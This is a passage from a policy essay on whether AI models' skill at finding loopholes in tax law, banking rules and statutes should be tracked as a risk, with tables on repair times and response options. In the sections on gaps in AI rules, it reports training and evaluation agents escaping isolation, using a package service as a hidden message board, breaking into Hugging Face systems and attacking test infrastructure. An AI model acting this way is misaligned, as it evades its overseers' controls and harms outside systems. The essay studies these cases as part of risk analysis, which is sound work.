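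The financial threshold of $200 billion is also high. American losses from shelters built on partnerships, trusts and similar entities were officially estimated at $91 billion for 2006. If AI raised such losses by half, the extra losses would be about $45 billion a year and would take more than four years to reach the threshold, which would give Congress some chance to respond.

Nobody can yet measure whether a model could cause such losses. The tests in law use nine puzzles and 36 tax strategies, and a score on them does not show how much money a model's ideas would cost a government.

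Law meets the novelty criterion better. Although people have always looked for loopholes, OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if it was previously out of reach for a given person or at a given cost. Most people can't afford tax advice at over $1,000 an hour, and no accounting firm can compare billions of pairs of legal authorities by hand. A model that did this reliably would meet OpenAI's definition.

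Most legal harm is neither immediate nor permanent. For example, a court can cancel a tax benefit years later. But if a court found the German rule on the medical council's working papers void, and somebody had already published the papers, a corrected rule could not make them secret again.

In finance, neither smart contracts nor banking rules clearly meet all five criteria. Smart contracts are easy to test, and thefts from them are often immediate and irreversible. But the ten models in SCONE-bench took a simulated $550.1 million from 207 contracts, which is less than 1% of even $100 billion. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks kept assets in separate vehicles partly so that they could hold less capital, and the losses contributed to the crisis. A model that helped many banks find similar gaps in banking rules could plausibly contribute to severe harm, but no published test measures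 whether a model can do this.

On this evidence, gap-finding in law and banking regulation does not qualify as a Tracked Category and better fits OpenAI's description of a Research Category. A skill can belong there because it needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because progress in it could undermine existing safeguards. Putting gap-finding there also avoids a circular result, in which the skill isn't tracked because there is no good test, so nobody builds one.

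### How long repairs take

Legal gaps can stay open for years, which is a strong argument for paying attention to them. The table compares some flaws in code, agency rules and statutes.

| Flaw | Who had to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty setting in OpenAI's training network (2026) | The company | It added new barriers within 11 days |
| Early payment of property tax (2017) | The American tax authority | It ruled against most attempts within days |
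| Airline miles from dollar coins | The US Mint | It stopped card payments 19 months after publicly clarifying the program's purpose |
| Tax on military death benefits | Congress | The error was still in the law almost four years later |
| Australia's ban on dual citizens in parliament | Parliament and voters | The government took six years to answer an inquiry |
| The *Deans Knight* tax plan | Canadian courts | The final ruling came about 15 years after the agreement |

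The OpenAI case shows how quickly a system's owner can respond. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a faulty network setting to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added barriers at two independent layers.

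The six cases suggest that repair speed depends more on who has to act than on whether the rules are software code. The American tax authority was as fast as a software company when it could act alone. Repairs took longest when a legislature, voters or several courts had to agree. However, six cases chosen because people wrote about them cannot establish typical repair times.

Legal loopholes also take longer to exploit than software flaws. After models found two new flaws in smart contracts, an attacker independently exploited one within four days. A company that finds a tax loophole has to set up the transactions, file a return and wait to see whether anyone objects. Officials have time to respond during this process, but only if they notice the plan.

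The cost of a gap depends on how much people take each month, how long they can continue, and what share the owner never recovers. Suppose a tax loophole costs $50 million a month for four years and the authority later recovers 70%. The loss is

$50 million × 48 × 0.3 = $720 million.

A gap in a statute can do more damage than one in software, even though a court can reverse most of the gains. Mythos Preview took $35 million from smart contracts in simulation. A single real theft of that size would cost far less than a gap in a statute can, even if nobody recovered any of the money.

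The main objection to tracking this skill is that courts block most legal exploits, as Ringe and Folkerts acknowledge, and that tax authorities in some countries also have general anti-avoidance rules. This is a good objection for tax, where an authority receives everyone's returns and employs lawyers to challenge them. It is weaker in other fields. If a factory owner exploits a gap in a pollution rule, the harm may fall on thousands of people who each lose too little to justify paying for a lawsuit, so the case may never reach a court.

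### Collecting gaps for later use

Someone who finds a gap can keep it secret and use it later. A tax adviser with a few private strategies already does this on a small scale. With a capable model, a large company or a hostile government might collect hundreds of gaps and use many of them at once. If a legislature can close 10 gaps a year and people start using 200 at once, the last one will stay open for 20 years.

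People can also keep software flaws in reserve, but the software's owners may fix or replace the code at any time. Many statutes stay the same for decades, so a secret legal gap should remain usable for longer.

Critics can reply that the harm would still be gradual and reversible. Legal exploits leave records such as tax returns, contracts and company filings. Two hundred new schemes would attract attention, and a legislature that usually takes years to change the law can pass an emergency law much faster. Nobody has shown that anyone has collected a large number of legal gaps.

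I find this reply convincing for a sudden attack, but less so for slow losses.

A reversible harm is undone only if someone acts to undo it. The error on military death benefits lasted almost four years even though nobody defended it. An organized group that profits from a gap has a reason to lobby against closing it.

A government could find some of the gaps in someone else's secret collection by running the same search. The untrained model in SocioHack kept returning to the same ideas, so two people who use the same model will probably find many of the same gaps. This helps a government only if its model is as good as the other side's and it can act on what it finds.

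### Gaps in the rules that govern AI

AI laws and safety frameworks are also rule systems, so a developer could use its own model to look for ways around them. The rules would then be least effective against the companies with the most capable models.

For now, this probably adds little to what company lawyers can do. Developers also have simpler ways to relax their own frameworks. OpenAI's framework deliberately allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk. A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did. The concern will become more serious as binding laws replace voluntary promises.

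Models could also exploit gaps in the controls on their own behavior, and some already have. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking evaluation with agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other and from the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, the agents could write files to an internal service for software packages, and they used it as a message board. They also reached the internet through it and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was a plain violation, but the message board fits the definition of an exploit because the system allowed the agents to write files, while OpenAI had meant to prevent them from communicating.

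OpenAI now tests for related behavior by giving models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra tried in none. These results measure willingness, so a model that never attacks the infrastructure may still know how to.

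OpenAI's loss-of-control levels already cover part of this skill. One example of a second-tier model is one that can identify and exploit gaps in monitoring systems if it has an incentive to. Nobody has tested whether a model that is good at getting around technical controls would also be good at finding gaps in an AI statute.

### Separating misuse from legal work

OpenAI limits the misuse of hacking skills by training models to refuse harmful requests and by giving approved defenders more access than other users. In OpenAI's tests designed to get around these refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company warns that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

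The same approach would be much harder to apply to law, because asking to pay as little tax as the law allows is part of ordinary legal practice, while asking to break into a stranger's computer is usually improper. A librarian would simply answer a parent who asked whether Ben may return his novel and borrow it again the same day. Refusals also depend heavily on wording, as SocioHack showed, so a model that declined to discuss loopholes might still put one in a tax plan.

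Using a gap can serve the public. A German citizen who challenges a provision that cites no legal basis helps keep the government within its powers, although the official who wrote it would see the challenge as an exploit.

A developer could not easily remove the skill either. When Moonshot took security material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, most of the improvement in hacking remained, and finding legal gaps may depend just as much on general ability. This is a good reason not to try to block the skill, but developers could still measure it, as they already do with hacking, which is also closely tied to ordinary programming.

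Restricting access can still give governments time to fix gaps, but less than legislatures need. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. If the lag is similar in law, a government with early access to a closed model would have less than a year before anyone could run a comparable open one. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, but a legislature would probably amend few statutes.

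### What governments have done so far

No tax authority or parliament appears to have published results from using a language model to search its own rules for gaps. The closest known step came when Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 of their tax strategies with researchers at the IRS. Other ideas, such as Diakopoulos's call to check existing laws and new drafts, are still only proposals.

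An agency might be doing this privately, and it would have good reason not to publish a list of gaps it had not yet closed. But it could safely publish how many candidate gaps a model produced and how many its lawyers confirmed, and no agency seems to have done that either.

To help software defenders, Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI plans to expand defensive use of Astra through a program called Daybreak Blue. No developer appears to offer a similar program to tax agencies or the offices that draft laws.

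### Four ways to respond

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A full category with thresholds | The developer has to act when a model reaches a set level | Nobody knows where to set the level or which safeguards would work |
| Regular measurement without thresholds | It is cheap and would reveal a trend | Nobody has to act on the results |
| Inclusion under cyber or loss-of-control risk | It uses tests and procedures that already exist | It leaves out most law and financial regulation |
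| Testing of draft laws by public bodies | It closes gaps before anyone can use them | Lawyers have to sort through false alarms, and old laws stay unchecked |

**A full category** would be the strongest commitment. Astra shows that a threshold can make a company delay a valuable model. For law, however, the developer would need to define a dangerous level, and current tests are too small to support one. The threshold could be so low that it catches models that are merely good at legal work, or so high that it might never apply. Even a sensible threshold would lead to safeguards that probably work badly, for the reasons above. This option would become more attractive if independent lawyers confirmed that a model could find many serious gaps at low cost.

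**Regular measurement** would cost little by comparison. Writing enough planted puzzles to make Sadler and Sherburn's test reasonably precise would cost about $60,000 to $200,000 at $300 an hour, and running the models would add a few hundred dollars. Developers could treat the skill as a Research Category. OpenAI already promises to measure skills in that category better and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. But a company could ignore a worrying result or stop publishing its findings. An outside body such as AISI could run the test instead, and a regulator could require developers to report the scores.

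**Including this skill under an existing risk category** works well for some rule systems. Smart contracts are software, so a cyber evaluation can cover them, and gaps in the controls on AI fit under loss of control. But tax and banking rules fit under neither category. OpenAI describes loss of control partly as autonomous conduct that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a person did it, and using a loophole may not be a crime. Stretching these categories to cover tax planning would also make them less clear to the people who apply them.

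**Testing draft laws** for exploitable gaps would address the harm most directly. Changing a bill is far easier than amending a statute that people have come to depend on. Testing would also protect against gaps found with any company's model, including open models that no safety framework controls.

The work of checking a model's reports looks manageable if the model is reasonably precise. Suppose a parliament considers 300 bills a year, a model reports 50 possible gaps in each, and a lawyer needs 20 minutes to judge one. Checking them all would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three lawyers working full time. With 1,000 reports per bill, it would take about 60 lawyers, which few drafting offices could afford. Nobody has published the false-alarm rate needed to tell which figure is closer.

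Draft testing has political limits too. A legislature may decline to close a gap that its members or their supporters want, and a government may not want to send an unpublished bill to a private company's servers. Running an open model on the government's own computers would solve the second problem, but the model would be somewhat weaker.

Regular measurement and draft testing would support each other. A drafting office would learn from scores on planted flaws which model to use and how many flaws that model was likely to miss. The office's lawyers would record how many reported gaps in real bills turned out to be genuine, which is data the researchers lack. A small trial could start with the public texts of bills that have already passed, and the office could keep any serious findings confidential until the legislature had fixed the gaps.
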